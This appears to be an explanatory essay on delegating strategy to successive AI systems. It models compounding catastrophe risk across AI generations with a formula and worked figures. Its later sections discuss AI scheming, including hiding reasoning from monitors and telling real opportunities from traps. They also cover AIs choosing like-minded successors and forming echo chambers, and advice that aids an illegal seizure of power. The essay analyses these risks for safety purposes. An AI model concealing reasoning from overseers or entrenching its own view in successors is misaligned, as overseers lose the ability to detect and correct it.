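Dai has come to think that people are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy. If that is right, an AI that matched the best experts would repeat their errors much faster. Thousands of copies of one AI would also disagree with one another less than four researchers do. As a remedy, Greenblatt proposes combining several ways of reasoning and testing each on questions with known answers. Dai's view also weakens the case for leaving decisions with people, since they would be no better at strategy than the experts the AI matched.

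### Do errors compound or get corrected?

The basin of good deference assumes that each AI makes the next one safer. Suppose the first AI in charge has a probability p of causing a catastrophe before its successor takes over, and that each later AI's probability is r times that of the one before. Over n generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − pr)(1 − pr²) … (1 − pr^(n−1))

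With a p of 10 percent and five generations, the total risk is 18 percent if the risk per generation halves each time, 41 percent if it stays the same, and 56 percent if it grows by a fifth. When it halves, more than half of the total comes from the first AI, so a basin doesn't make up for a bad start, although it makes a good one more valuable.

Nobody knows what r would be, and it may differ between kinds of error. If an AI chooses a training method that fails, it can see the result and try another. If it is wrong about what makes a successor trustworthy, it may pick successors that share its view, and every later check will seem to confirm that view. Greenblatt warns that AIs doing the equivalent of ten or twenty years of human work in a few months could become deluded or form echo chambers. They might also misjudge how much effort to spend on improving their own judgment, because that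 is hard to measure too.

### Can AI gain judgment without becoming more dangerous?

According to the diagram essay, good strategic judgment can be at least partly separated from the ability to scheme. To scheme, an AI also has to hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it and tell real opportunities from traps, and better judgment about arms control or research priorities wouldn't automatically provide those skills. A company whose AI had gained such judgment could stop training sooner, with a less capable model, and spend the time it saved on testing.

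A commenter on the essay described a case where this would fail. An AI might already have goals that conflict with people's but be too muddled or short-sighted to realise it. Teaching it to reason more clearly about its situation could turn a harmless system into a scheming one, so its developer would want it to be as weak at such reasoning as possible. Good strategic advice could also help a chief executive or government seize power illegally. Checking the AI for scheming wouldn't prevent that, because whoever gave the orders would also control the checks.

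The benefit of improving an AI's judgment also depends on how the company decides when to stop training. If it planned to stop once the AI's judgment was good enough, it can stop earlier. But if it trains until a fixed date, the AI will be just as powerful as it would have been without the improvement, and somewhat better at scheming.
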